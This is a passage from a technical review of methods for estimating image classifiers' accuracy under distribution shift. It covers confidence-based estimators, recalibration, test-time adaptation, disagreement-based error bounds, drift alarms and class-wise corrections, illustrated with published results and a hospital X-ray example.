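Ovadia and colleagues had already shown that models become overconfident as images become more corrupted. Su and colleagues tested whether new subtypes cause worse overconfidence than corruption does. They applied 15 kinds of corruption at five severities to images of the seen subtypes, and interpolated to find the severity at which each corruption lowered ResNet-50's accuracy as much as the new subtypes did. They then compared how many percentage points confidence fell in each case.

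| Dataset | Corruption | New subtypes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 18.6 | 10.8 |
| Living-17 | 19.0 | 8.9 |
| Nonliving-26 | 23.1 | 16.2 |
| iNaturalist | 8.3 | 3.8 |
| Average | 17.3 | 9.9 |

For the same loss of accuracy, confidence fell by 17.3 points under corruption and 9.9 under new subtypes. The iNaturalist row is the least certain, because only 3 of the 15 corruptions could be matched to its small loss of accuracy, compared with 11 to 14 for the other rows.

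The regression version of DoC can underestimate the fall in accuracy on these shifts, because the labelled shifts used to fit its line are often corruptions. On Living-17, accuracy falls by about 1.7 points for each point of confidence lost under a matched corruption, but by about 3.6 points under new subtypes. A line fitted on the corruptions would therefore predict less than half of the true fall on new subtypes.

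### What the estimators would have said

Su and colleagues did not test any accuracy estimators, but AC and DoC can be calculated from averages that the paper reports. The last three columns of the table are calculated from those averages, not taken from the paper. The final column assumes a line through zero with the slope of the matched corruptions. All figures are percentages for ResNet-50.

| Dataset | Accuracy, seen | Accuracy, unseen | AC | DoC | DoC, line from corruptions |
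|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 91 | 61 | 82 | 80 | 73 |
| Living-17 | 89 | 57 | 84 | 80 | 74 |
| Nonliving-26 | 84 | 45 | 72 | 68 | 57 |
| iNaturalist | 76 | 64 | 83 | 73 | 71 |

On Living-17, confidence fell from 93.4% to 84.4%. AC would have overestimated accuracy by 28 points and DoC by 23. The fitted line would have overestimated it by 17 points, even with corruptions of exactly the right severity.

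On iNaturalist, AC's estimate for the unseen species is higher than the model's accuracy on the seen ones. A user relying on AC would conclude that the model had improved, when its accuracy had fallen by nearly 13 points. The model was already overconfident by 10 points on the seen species, and DoC removes that part of AC's error.

ATC is harder to assess because it depends on the whole distribution of confidences, not just the mean. The fall in AUROC shows that right and wrong answers overlap more in confidence, but it doesn't give the rates of false corrects and false incorrects. Another result in the paper allows a rough estimate. Su and colleagues set a confidence threshold that 5% of seen-subtype images fell below. On the three ImageNet-based datasets, 12–16% of unseen-subtype images fell below it, which is 2.4 to 3.2 times the rate for seen subtypes. On iNaturalist, 6% did.

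ResNet-50's error on Living-17's seen subtypes is 10.8%, so ATC would choose a higher threshold, with 10.8% of those images below it. If the same ratio held at that threshold, 26–35% of the unseen-subtype images would fall below it and ATC would estimate 65–74% accuracy. That is better than AC or DoC but still 9 to 17 points too high. This estimate is only rough because the ratio could well be different at the higher threshold. Still, Garg and colleagues measured an error of 11 points for ATC on Living-17, which is in the same range.

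### Why recalibrating on source data isn't enough

Su and colleagues tried to correct the overconfidence with temperature scaling and with vector scaling, which adjusts each class's logit separately. They fitted both on held-out images of the seen subtypes. The table gives ResNet-50's ECE in percentage points.

| Dataset | Unseen, unscaled | Unseen, temperature | Unseen, vector | Seen, temperature |
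|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 21.7 | 17.8 | 16.6 | 1.4 |
| Living-17 | 27.6 | 19.6 | 25.3 | 2.2 |
| Nonliving-26 | 26.5 | 18.7 | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| iNaturalist | 19.3 | 8.3 | 12.5 | 1.4 |

Temperature scaling nearly eliminated the calibration error on seen subtypes. It also reduced the error on unseen subtypes, but most of it remained on every dataset except iNaturalist. Vector scaling, which fits more parameters, transferred to unseen subtypes less well than temperature scaling on three of the four datasets.

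The fitting data contain too little overconfidence. On Living-17's seen subtypes, mean confidence exceeds accuracy by only 4 points, so a mild temperature corrects the excess. Nothing in those images shows that it will be 28 points on other subtypes. Reweighting the source images to resemble the target doesn't solve this, because hardly any of them are like the new subtypes.

Su and colleagues also fitted a temperature using the labels of the unseen subtypes, to see what the right value would have been. It was about 2 to 3, compared with 1.2 to 1.7 when fitted on seen subtypes. It cut the ECE on unseen subtypes to between 2 and 5 points but raised the ECE on seen subtypes to about 10 points. A hospital with a mixture of seen and unseen subtypes would therefore need to know which images were which, and confidence is a poor way to tell them apart. In Living-17, an image of an unseen subtype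 has lower confidence than one of a seen subtype only 72% of the time.

Temperature scaling fitted on source data can fail under corruption too. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image encoders on satellite and aerial photos, keeping each encoder fixed and training a simple classifier on its features. Under medium simulated cloud, temperature scaling left the average ECE of the encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images essentially unchanged (0.400 before and 0.403 after). A Gaussian process, which can become less certain away from its training data, roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud but tripled the ECE on clear images.

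Roschewitz and colleagues found a simple way to lower the confidence that temperature scaling produces. They added unrelated photos of textures to the labelled source images and gave each texture photo a target of equal probability for every class. Confident predictions on these photos then count as mistakes, which pushes the temperature up. Adding texture photos equal to about 10% of the labelled set improved calibration under shift across their eight tasks, including the medical ones. But calibration often got worse on unshifted data, and the method didn't help when they averaged several models.

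A higher temperature should help AC more than DoC. Suppose a model's average confidence equals its accuracy at hospital A, the source, and exceeds it by 18 points at hospital B. If a higher temperature lowers confidence by 8 points at A and 9 at B, AC's error at B falls from 18 points to 9. But DoC subtracts the gap at A, which is now −8 points, so its accuracy estimate for B is still 17 points too high. The higher temperature helps DoC only if it lowers confidence more at B than at A.

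### How many subtypes the model has seen

The damage from new subtypes was very uneven. ImageNet-25 has 117 breeds of dog in its training data, and on unseen breeds ResNet-50's accuracy fell only from 98.7% to 96.0%. It has three kinds of big cat, and on unseen kinds accuracy fell from 96.0% to 5.3%, with an ECE of 81 points. (One of the other classes is "cat", which may be where many of the unseen big cats ended up.)

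Across the 25 classes, overconfidence on unseen subtypes tended to be higher when the class had fewer seen subtypes (rank correlation −0.82). Class difficulty does not seem to explain this, because accuracy on the seen subtypes did not help predict overconfidence once Su and colleagues accounted for the number of subtypes.

They also tested the effect by training ResNet-50 on one, two, three or four subtypes per class, keeping the number of images per class the same. With one subtype, ECE was 30.6 points higher on unseen subtypes than on seen ones. With four, the gap was 22.6 points, and accuracy on unseen subtypes had risen from 26% to 46%. Variety therefore helps even without more data, perhaps because a model that has to recognise several subtypes learns more of what they have in common.

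A hospital could count how many forms of each disease the training data contain and treat a low count as a warning sign. The count is too crude to correct the estimate for any one disease. Unseen types of footwear had a lower ECE than unseen types of vegetables, even though the training data contained only 4 subtypes of footwear and 11 of vegetables. But when Su and colleagues kept only the better-covered half of the classes, average overconfidence fell from 21.6 points to 10.2.

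### Pretraining

Most image classifiers now start from a network pretrained on a large general collection of images, not from random weights. Su and colleagues repeated the ImageNet-25 test with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet's original 1,000 classes. ECE rose by 12.8 points on unseen subtypes, compared with 19.2 in the earlier test. Accuracy fell by 28.0 points, compared with 30.3 before, and confidence fell by 14.5, compared with 11.2, so DoC would still have overestimated accuracy by about 13.5 points.

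Pretraining also made new subtypes easier to detect. Without it, a score based on the distance between an image's features and those of the seen classes was slightly worse than chance at telling unseen from seen subtypes, with an AUROC of 0.45. With pretraining, the AUROC rose to 0.75. Training only on broad labels does little to separate subtypes in a network's features, but the pretrained network had learned to distinguish many of them.

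In a broader comparison, Roschewitz and colleagues tested classifiers trained from random weights against ones fine-tuned from large pretrained models, including DINOv2, CLIP, SigLIP and MAE. The fine-tuned classifiers were better calibrated under shift with every recalibration method tested. Model size did not explain the difference, because a network of the same size trained from random weights did worse.

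CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, can classify images without fine-tuning by comparing each image with a short description of each class. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Confidence Gap*, measured an average ECE of 5.0 points for CLIP used this way on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, although its average accuracy was only 57%. Since the ECE can't be smaller than the calibration gap, AC would have been off by at most 5 points on average. However, CLIP was trained on a huge variety of web images, so drawings and sketches are much more familiar to it than to a model trained only on ImageNet photos.

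Hekler and colleagues suggest that pretraining on similar data may matter for calibration under corruption, because the calibration error of recent networks fell under corruption on ImageNet but rose under corruption after they were fine-tuned on skin lesions. The architecture may still contribute, since ConvNeXt had a lower calibration error on the corrupted skin images than the other networks they tested.

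Pretraining on images like those in the task doesn't guarantee good calibration. Lehmann and colleagues compared encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images with encoders pretrained on everyday photos, and found almost no difference in accuracy or calibration on undamaged images. Under medium cloud, on the two datasets where every encoder received ordinary colour images, the specialised encoders had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.44, compared with 0.25 for the general ones.

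They suggest that the specialised encoders' features change too little when an image is damaged to lower the classifier's confidence. The evidence is only correlational, and one encoder, Panopticon, had stable features without much overconfidence. But it shows a risk that a model trained to ignore differences between images will also ignore those that make its answers unreliable.

Confidence also stopped ranking predictions reliably in these models. On clear images, dropping the least confident 10% of predictions raised the accuracy of the rest. This benefit disappeared as corruption grew, and for the most overconfident encoders, dropping those predictions lowered accuracy. A user could not have picked a safe encoder from its calibration on clear images, because the encoders' calibration ranking on those images was almost unrelated to their ranking under medium cloud (a Kendall correlation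 of 0.07).

### Adapting the model before estimating its accuracy

Instead of keeping the model fixed, Hospital B might adapt it using its unlabelled X-rays and then estimate the adapted model's accuracy. This is risky for confidence-based estimators, because many adaptation methods work by raising confidence.

TENT, a widely used method, updates part of the network to lower the entropy of its predictions on the new data. This makes the predictions more confident, whether or not they are right. The update can improve accuracy, but it raises the accuracy estimate from average confidence (AC) even when accuracy doesn't improve.

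*Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) reports that adapting a model to noisy CIFAR-10 images with TENT tripled its calibration error, which kept rising with further updates even though the type of noise stayed the same. *Contrastive Residual Energy Test-time Adaptation* (2025) found that minimising entropy raised confidence at every severity of corruption, and raised it faster on more corrupted images, where models tend to make the most mistakes.

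Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues (2024) tested AC directly on adapted models in *AETTA*. They used six adaptation methods on heavily corrupted images and applied temperature scaling to the confidences. The model either adapted to each of 15 corruptions separately or went through all 15 in a row without being reset. The table gives AC's estimation error in percentage points.

| Dataset | Separate corruptions, average | All in a row, average | All in a row, worst method |
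|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6.4 | 15.3 | 41.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 25.4 | 40.7 | 76.6 |
| ImageNet | 21.7 | 19.7 | 21.9 |

Lee and colleagues compared the estimates with the accuracy on batches of only 64 images, so a few points of each error are probably due to chance. The largest errors came when adaptation collapsed, meaning that the model began to put nearly every image into a few classes and its confidence rose as its accuracy fell.

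Running the adapted model on labelled source images again can reveal such a collapse. In the worst case in the table, the model's accuracy on source images was within 1.7 points of its accuracy on the corrupted ones, while AC was off by 76.6 points. The check is much less useful when adaptation works. With another method on the same images, source accuracy differed from accuracy on the corrupted images by 46 points. Lee and colleagues didn't test DoC or ATC, which need labelled source data. Anyone using them on an adapted model should recompute the source accuracy, mean confidence and threshold with that model, since the old values came from the model before adaptation.

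The original model's confidences are sometimes a better guide to accuracy than the adapted model's. Liang and colleagues studied a method that adjusts CLIP's text descriptions separately for each image. On the four ImageNet variants, it raised average accuracy from 57.2% to 60.7% but raised the ECE from 5.0 to 11.9 points. They then set each image's temperature to bring the adapted model's confidence close to the original model's. This reduced the ECE to 5.3 points without labels and kept the gain in accuracy. It worked because the original CLIP was well calibrated on those images and adaptation changed its accuracy only slightly. If hospital B's original model were already overconfident on B's X-rays, matching its confidence would restore that overconfidence.

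## How often the estimates are too optimistic, and bounds that err on the safe side

On the new subtypes that Su and colleagues tested, AC and DoC would have overestimated accuracy on all four datasets. The mean estimation error doesn't show whether estimates are too high or too low. The difference matters because an overestimate could lead a hospital to rely on a bad model, while an underestimate might only lead it to check a good one unnecessarily.

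Coverage is the share of target datasets on which the predicted error is at least as large as the true error, so low coverage means the estimates are often too optimistic. Suppose two estimators predict a model's error rate (in %) at five hospitals.

| | Hospital 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean estimation error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True error | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 40 | | |
| Estimator X | 15 | 20 | 25 | 35 | 45 | 5 points | 100% |
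| Estimator Y | 9 | 13 | 18 | 25 | 25 | 5 points | 0% |

The mean error is the same, but Y is too optimistic everywhere, and at the last hospital it underestimates the error by 15 points. An estimator that was equally likely to be too high or too low would have a coverage of about 50%. High coverage alone doesn't make an estimator useful, since predicting 100% error everywhere would achieve it, so coverage has to be read together with the mean error.

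### How AC, DoC and ATC err

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, measured the coverage of the older estimators on 11 image benchmarks, including the BREEDS tasks, satellite images, tissue slides and several collections that pair photos with clip art or sketches. They trained models in five ways and applied temperature scaling on source data before using any estimator.

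Two of the five training methods, DANN and CDAN, are domain-adversarial. They use unlabelled target images during training and penalise the network when its features distinguish source images from target images. The table gives their results separately. "Overestimate" is the average amount by which an estimator overstated accuracy, counting only the cases where it did so.

| | Mean error | Coverage | Overestimate | Mean error, adversarial | Coverage, adversarial | Overestimate, adversarial |
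|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 10.6 | 12% | 11.8 | 10.8 | 2% | 10.9 |
| DoC | 10.5 | 17% | 12.2 | 10.9 | 2% | 11.0 |
| ATC | 6.7 | 30% | 8.4 | 8.4 | 18% | 10.0 |

Without domain-adversarial training, ATC overstated accuracy on 70% of the shifts, by 8.4 points on average. Those cases account for 5.9 of the 6.7 points of mean error, so on the other 30% ATC was too low by less than 3 points. Overall, then, its accuracy estimates were about 5 points too high. (Confidence optimal transport, another estimator in the comparison, was similar, with a mean error of 6.9 points and 26% coverage.)

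The overestimates also grew as the true accuracy fell, so the estimators were least reliable on the shifts where a hospital most needs a warning.

Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, repeated most of this comparison and added a dataset of online comments. ATC's mean error was 6.6 points and its coverage was 29%. They followed the original set-up closely, so the agreement is better evidence that the result is reproducible than that it holds for other kinds of data.

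### A second classifier that disagrees

Rosenfeld and Garg propose an upper bound on the error instead of a best guess. Two classifiers disagree on an image if they predict different classes for it. For the model h and any other classifier g, the disagreement discrepancy is

Δ(h, g) = share of target images on which they disagree − share of source images on which they disagree.

If g were always right, disagreeing with it would be the same as making a mistake. So

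error_T = error_S + Δ(h, truth).

The true labels for the target data are unknown, so the method measures the model's error against the predictions of another classifier, chosen to make that error as high as possible.

1. Run the trained model on source and target images and keep its internal features or its logits.
2. Train a second classifier, called the critic, on those numbers. Reward it for agreeing with the model on source images and for disagreeing on target images.
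3. Repeat with different starting points and settings, and keep the critic with the largest discrepancy on held-out images.
4. Add that discrepancy to the model's source error, plus an allowance for sampling error.

Suppose the model is wrong on 10% of hospital A's images. The critic disagrees with the model on 3% of A's images and 21% of B's. The discrepancy is 18 points, so the bound on B's error is 28% before adding the sampling allowance.

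The critic is a linear classifier, a simple rule. If such a rule can match the model at A but disagree with it on a fifth of B's images, the data from A give little reason to prefer the model's answers at B to the rule's. If no simple rule can do this, the model could be badly wrong at B only if the true labels followed a more complicated rule.

Since no method can be right for every shift, the bound still needs an assumption, which is that

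Δ(h, truth) ≤ Δ(h, critic).

Rosenfeld and Garg argue that this is reasonable because the true labels don't depend on the model's weaknesses, while the critic was trained to exploit them. If it holds, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

error_T ≤ error_S + Δ(h, critic) + √( (n_S + 4n_T) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T) ),

where n_S and n_T are the numbers of held-out images, and the first two terms on the right come from those images. With 5,000 images from each hospital and δ = 0.01, the last term is 4.8 points, which raises the bound in the example to about 33%. With only 68 target images, as in the smallest BREEDS test sets, it is at least 18 points.

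Apart from sampling error, the bound holds exactly when the assumption does, so target labels can sometimes confirm the assumption afterwards. Rosenfeld and Garg checked shifts with at least 500 target images, allowing a one-in-a-million chance of a false confirmation. They confirmed the assumption for 56% of those shifts with a critic trained on features and 26% with one trained on logits. The check was inconclusive for the remaining shifts, so the assumption may still have held there.

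They also predicted that the bound could fail after domain-adversarial training. If a critic agrees with the model on images from A and disagrees on images from B, we can predict where an image came from by guessing B when the two classifiers disagree and A when they agree. On an equal mix of images from A and B, this guess is right with probability (1 + Δ)/2, where Δ is the discrepancy, or 70% of the time when Δ is 0.4. Domain-adversarial training penalises features that allow such guesses, so it can remove the critics that would have revealed the model's mistakes while the mistakes remain.

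### What the caution costs

The table gives the results for the bound with δ = 0.01. The version without a sampling term is not guaranteed to hold, even if the assumption is true.

| | Mean error | Coverage | Mean error, adversarial | Coverage, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATC, for comparison | 6.7 | 30% | 8.4 | 18% |
| Bound on logits, no sampling term | 8.3 | 76% | 6.4 | 42% |
| Bound on logits | 15.0 | 99% | 9.4 | 75% |
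| Bound on features | 28.1 | 100% | 19.2 | 100% |

Without domain-adversarial training, the bound on logits almost never exceeded the true accuracy, and when it did, it was by only 0.1 points. But its mean error was 15.0 points, more than twice ATC's. A model that is 80% accurate at hospital B would typically get a lower bound of about 65%, and a hospital that required 75% would reject it.

A critic that uses features can disagree in more ways than one that uses logits, because a network usually has far more features than classes. This makes the bound safer but looser. At 28.1 points, it would often be too loose to be useful.

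As predicted, the coverage of the bound based on logits fell to 75% with domain-adversarial training, far below the nominal 99%. Its failures were still smaller than ATC's, averaging 5.3 points compared with 10.0. A hospital that used B's images in this kind of training would need the version of the bound based on features.

Dropping the sampling term is a reasonable compromise for someone who wants a cautious estimate but doesn't need a guarantee. For models trained without the adversarial methods, the resulting estimate had a mean error only 1.6 points higher than ATC's and more than twice the coverage. Its overestimates were still large, averaging 7.2 points.

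### Making the older estimators more cautious

ATC's estimates are usually too high, so an obvious fix is to subtract a safety margin. Rosenfeld and Garg tried this by leaving out each benchmark in turn, finding the constant that gave a chosen coverage on the other ten, and testing it on the one left out. The table shows the results without domain-adversarial training.

| | Mean error | Coverage | Overestimate when it fails |
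|---|---|---|---|
| ATC, aiming for 90% | 11.7 | 90.0% | 7.2 |
| ATC, aiming for 95% | 15.0 | 94.4% | 8.8 |
| ATC, aiming for 99% | 30.9 | 97.8% | 12.7 |
| Bound on logits | 15.0 | 98.9% | 0.1 |

According to the paper's main text, the adjusted estimators have a higher mean error than the bound, but for ATC this is true only at the highest coverage. With a target of 90% coverage, shifted ATC reached the target, and its mean error was 3.3 points lower than the bound's. It is a reasonable choice for someone who can accept an estimate that is far too optimistic on one shift in ten.

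It works poorly for anyone who can't. At the same mean error as the bound, shifted ATC overstated accuracy by nearly 9 points when it failed. Aiming for 99% still fell short and doubled the mean error, because a constant large enough for the worst distribution shifts is also applied to the mild ones. AC and DoC did worse at that setting, with mean errors of about 47 points. Multiplying the estimates by a constant instead of shifting them had similar problems.

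More unlabelled images would shrink the bound's sampling term but wouldn't help shifted ATC much. Unlike the bound, shifted ATC also needs labelled target datasets to set its shift.

### Tighter bounds and a flaw in the training

Mishra and Liu noticed that the critic's training goals conflict when hospitals A and B have similar images, because it is trained to agree with the model on images from A and disagree with it on nearly identical ones from B. Their version, ODD, trains another classifier to tell images from A and B apart, and gives each image from B less weight in the critic's training the more it looks like one from A. This requires the further assumption that, on the kinds of image common at both hospitals, the model is wrong no more often at B than at A.

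On logits and without domain-adversarial training, ODD lowered the mean error from 15.3 to 11.9 points, but coverage fell from 98.9% to 93.4%. The bound is supposed to guarantee 99%, and Mishra and Liu suspect that their method sometimes overestimates how similar the two sets of images are. Shifted ATC had almost the same mean error at 90% coverage, but ODD overstated accuracy by less when it failed, by 2.9 points compared with 7.2 for ATC.

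A more basic problem concerns how the critic learns to disagree. Counts of disagreements change in jumps, so gradient-based training needs a smooth substitute. Rosenfeld and Garg used, up to a constant factor,

log(1 + exp(logit of the model's class − mean of the other logits)),

where the logits are the critic's. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, prove that with more than two classes, even perfect training on this loss can miss the largest discrepancy. The ideal critic contradicts the model on every kind of image that is more common on the target than on the source. With ten classes, their result implies that a critic trained on this loss does so only for images at least 1.8 times as common on the target. It therefore finds too little disagreement, and the bound can come out too low.

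Their replacement is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability that the critic gives to the model's class. Across 130 combinations of shift and model, the new loss found the larger discrepancy in almost 80%. The resulting bounds also kept closer to their promised failure rate for most values of δ. But when δ was very small, the bounds failed more often than promised with either loss, so "99% certain" is better read as a rough description than as an exact guarantee. (*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) derives a sharper guarantee by changing how the model itself is trained, which doesn't help with a model already in use.)

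### Alarms instead of estimates

Sometimes a hospital only needs to know whether accuracy has dropped by more than it can accept. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test for this. The method computes 12 signals from the model's outputs, including maximum confidence and entropy. A logistic regression, fitted on labelled source data, uses these signals to estimate the probability that a prediction is correct. The test compares the average of these probabilities on the new data with their average on source test data.

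The test assumes that accuracy has fallen by more than a chosen margin. It returns "suitable" if the data reject that hypothesis and "inconclusive" otherwise. On satellite images, with a margin of zero, it never returned "suitable" when accuracy had fallen by more than 3 points. Accuracy fell that much in about 8,400 of nearly 29,000 experiments, but the experiments reuse 46 slices of data and three models, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent experiments would.

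Satellite images were also a fairly easy case for DoC. On Living-17's new subtypes, mean confidence fell by only 9 points, while accuracy fell much more. A test based on mean confidence could detect the drop in confidence with a margin of zero, but with a margin of 10 points it could pass the model as suitable.

The test's guarantee has the same weakness as DoC. To limit false "suitable" verdicts, one has to replace the margin m with

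m + source gap − target gap,

where the gaps are those of the estimated probabilities. The correction is the change in the calibration gap, which is exactly what makes DoC wrong, and measuring it takes target labels. Pouget and colleagues state that no guarantee is possible without it, and suggest labelling a small sample of the new data from time to time. They made no such correction in their experiments.

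Other alarms also use disagreement, as the critic does. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces D3M, which gives the network a last layer that can produce many slightly different sets of predictions. D3M measures how much the most extreme set differs from the average prediction on batches of source data, and raises an alarm if the difference on a new batch is unusually large. A hospital can run it without keeping the training data.

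One test of D3M used hospital records and a model that predicts death within 14 days. When the model was trained on patients from before 2018, its performance barely fell in later years and D3M raised few alarms. When the model was trained on adults aged 18 to 52 and then applied to data that included other ages, its performance fell and D3M detected the drop. D3M was less reliable on small batches. With 50 examples, it detected 99% of the performance drops on tissue slides but 69% on a heart disease dataset, where its detection rate varied widely between runs. Detectron, an older method that needs the training data and retrains a model for each check, had a higher detection rate than D3M in six of nine comparisons.

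An alarm also should not go off when a shift does no harm. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, tested this on 14 datasets with TabPFN and TabICL, two models for tabular data that classify new rows using labelled examples included in their input. Their own alarm, CALD, briefly retrains the last part of the model to change its predictions on the new batch while keeping its predictions on labelled source examples correct. It goes off if this is unusually easy. They set every alarm to go off on 5% of source batches and counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points. The table averages their results over seven harmful and seven harmless shifts.

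| Alarm | Correct alarms, harmful shifts | Correct silence, harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum confidence | 95% | 45% |
| CALD on TabICL | 95% | 57% |
| CALD on TabPFN | 77% | 47% |

Plain confidence detected nearly all the harmful shifts, as many as the better version of CALD. But confidence also gave a false alarm on more than half of the harmless batches. On Adult, a dataset for predicting income, accuracy rose by 9.4 points after the shift, but the confidence alarm went off every time. CALD's results are somewhat optimistic because its learning rates were chosen using data with known shifts.

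CALD also had false alarms, and the paper proves that no alarm based only on a model's features can avoid them entirely. Accuracy falls only if more of the new data is of a kind the model tends to get wrong. If hospital B sends more images of a kind the model always gets right, an alarm may go off because the data have changed, even though the model's accuracy has risen.

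## Corrections that add what confidence leaves out

AC, DoC and ATC reduce each prediction to a single score, such as the model's confidence. This leaves out which class the model predicted, how far the image is from anything in the training data, how often the model predicts each class, and whether a second model would have given the same answer. Researchers have built corrections that use each of these, and each correction adds its own assumption.

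### A threshold for each class

ATC's single threshold can hide overconfidence in common classes and underconfidence in rare ones, because the two errors cancel on source data. Suppose hospital A has 1,000 labelled X-rays. The model labels 900 of them healthy, 855 correctly, and 100 pneumonia, 60 correctly. It makes 85 mistakes, so ATC sets its threshold so that 85 images fall below it. If 60 of those images are pneumonia predictions, ATC counts 40 pneumonia predictions as correct when 60 are, and 875 healthy predictions as correct when 855 are, but its total of 915 is still right.

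At hospital B, the model calls half the images pneumonia. If nothing changes within each predicted class, ATC estimates an accuracy of 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 97.2% = 68.6%, while the true accuracy is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 95% = 77.5%.

Li and colleagues avoid this by fitting a threshold t_j for each class j, using only the source images that the model assigns to that class:

P_S(confidence > t_j | predicted class is j) = P_S(prediction is right | predicted class is j).

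The estimated accuracy is the share of target images whose confidence is above the threshold for their predicted class. In the example, pneumonia predictions get a lower threshold, with 60 of the 100 above it, and healthy predictions get a higher one, with 855 of the 900 above it. The estimate for hospital B is 77.5%.

This works as long as "healthy" predictions are right equally often at both hospitals, and label shift breaks that condition. In the earlier chest-clinic example, 96% of the model's "healthy" predictions are right when 10% of patients have pneumonia, but only 71% are right when half do, because many more of them are missed cases. A threshold from hospital A can reflect this drop only if the model has low confidence in its predictions for the missed cases. When Li and colleagues tested a target containing only the two rarest classes, class-wise fitting lowered the estimation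 error from 27.0 to 21.7 points, which is still very large.

Their main accuracy tests covered 197 shifts. They thinned the training sets of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 until the commonest class had 100 times as many images as the rarest, then tested on 95 corrupted versions of each. They also trained a skin-lesion classifier on one collection and tested it on seven from other institutions. The table gives estimation errors in percentage points. (The temperature here is the one that makes mean confidence equal accuracy on the source, not the one that maximizes likelihood.)

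| Estimator | One parameter for all classes | One per class |
|---|---|---|
| AC with temperature scaling | 7.33 | 7.06 |
| DoC | 10.40 | 9.76 |
| ATC | 4.38 | 3.50 |
| ATC after temperature scaling | 4.45 | 2.93 |

ATC improved most, and using a separate temperature for each class improved it further. But the held-out CIFAR images kept their original class balance, so even the rarest class had plenty of labelled examples for setting its threshold. A hospital's held-out images would normally include few cases of a rare disease from which to set a threshold.

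Class-wise ATC seems to be less accurate when each class has few labelled examples. In *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) found that it had lower error than ordinary ATC on ten of 15 datasets. But on ImageNet-V2 its error was 5.4 points, compared with 1.9 for ordinary ATC, and on RxRx1, a set of microscope images, it was 8.9 compared with 6.0. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and RxRx1 has 1,139, so each class's threshold depends on only a few images. For such cases, Li and colleagues suggest letting classes with similar numbers of predictions share a parameter.

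### Estimating more than accuracy

If 10% of patients have pneumonia, a model that calls everyone healthy is 90% accurate. Hospital B would learn more from the model's sensitivity, the share of pneumonia patients it catches. Class-wise calibration lets the hospital estimate this. Suppose the model calls 100 patients pneumonia cases with a mean calibrated confidence of 0.60, which implies 60 real cases. It calls another 900 healthy, and their mean calibrated probability of pneumonia is 0.05, which implies 45 missed cases. The estimated sensitivity is 60/105, or 57%.

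Li and colleagues built this into a free tool, MOVAL, and tested it on six tasks with 6,572 test settings. Three were the classification tasks above, and three were segmentation tasks. In these, a model outlines the heart, the prostate or brain lesions on MRI scans by classifying every pixel. Most pixels are background, so a single correction for all classes mainly fits the background.

| Quantity estimated | Error, one parameter | Error, one per class |
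|---|---|---|
| F1, classification | 21.3 | 14.0 |
| Sensitivity, classification | 20.4 | 15.0 |
| Precision, classification | 31.2 | 27.0 |
| F1, heart (2D) | 12.9 | 4.7 |
| F1, prostate and brain lesions (3D) | 15.4 | 4.7 |

Class-wise fitting removed well over half the error for segmentation. The classification estimates also improved, but the F1 estimate was still off by 14 points, which limits its use. The estimate of precision, the share of pneumonia predictions that are right, was off by 27 points. Li and colleagues advise treating precision estimates as only a rough guide when the class is very rare or its frequency has changed, and checking them against a small labelled sample.

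The full tool averages the calibrated probabilities from three methods, some of which use entropy or other scores in place of confidence. According to the paper's introduction, it cuts estimation error by 43% in real-world classification and by more than 50% in segmentation. But in the results, the estimation error for classification accuracy over all three tasks falls by only 36%, from 4.86 to 3.09 points. For segmentation, the F1 error falls by 51% in 2D and 52% in 3D, in each case compared with the best existing method.

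It is hard to tell how much of this comes from averaging the methods. The combined tool's F1 error in 3D segmentation is 7.7 points, but the class-wise methods alone average 4.7 in the table above, so the two sets of averages can't cover the same tests in the same way. The best combination also varied with the task and the metric. A hospital would have to choose one without knowing which works best on its own data, and class-wise ATC is a simpler starting point.

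MOVAL is meant for changes in scanners and imaging protocols. Li and colleagues warn against relying on it when the patient population changes or when the two hospitals define a label differently.

### Distance from the training data

Softmax probabilities compare the classes with one another and always add up to 1, so one class may receive nearly all of the probability even when an image is unlike anything in the training data. Roschewitz and Glocker therefore add a distance check to ATC.

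1. Run the model on the training images and store the features from its second-to-last layer.
2. For each held-out source image, find the 25 training images with the closest features and average the distances to them.
3. Set a distance limit that 99% of the held-out images are within.
4. On the target, count a prediction as right only if its confidence is above ATC's threshold and its average distance is within the limit.

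The best version sets a separate limit for each class, because features cluster more tightly in some classes than in others. The general limit applies to any class with fewer than 20 held-out images.

In the earlier example with ten X-rays from hospital B, ATC estimated 60% accuracy whether the model had made four mistakes or seven. If the images with confidences of 0.96, 0.89 and 0.84 are too far from the training data, the check lowers the estimate to 30%. That is correct if the model made seven mistakes, but 30 points too low if it made four.

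The check can only lower an estimate. If ATC's estimate is too high by e points and the check rejects a further r% of images, the new error is e − r, which is an improvement if r is less than 2e. If the estimate was already right or too low, the check makes it worse. Since ATC's estimates tend to be too high, lowering them usually moves them in the right direction.

Roschewitz and Glocker tested 259 pretrained models on ImageNet and 18 to 30 models on each of the other datasets. The table gives estimation errors in percentage points after temperature scaling. In PACS, models are trained on photographs and tested on paintings, cartoons and sketches.

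| Target data | DoC | ATC | ATC with distance check |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 4.9 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 19.3 | 6.1 | 3.3 |
| ImageNet-A | 38.7 | 26.8 | 18.0 |
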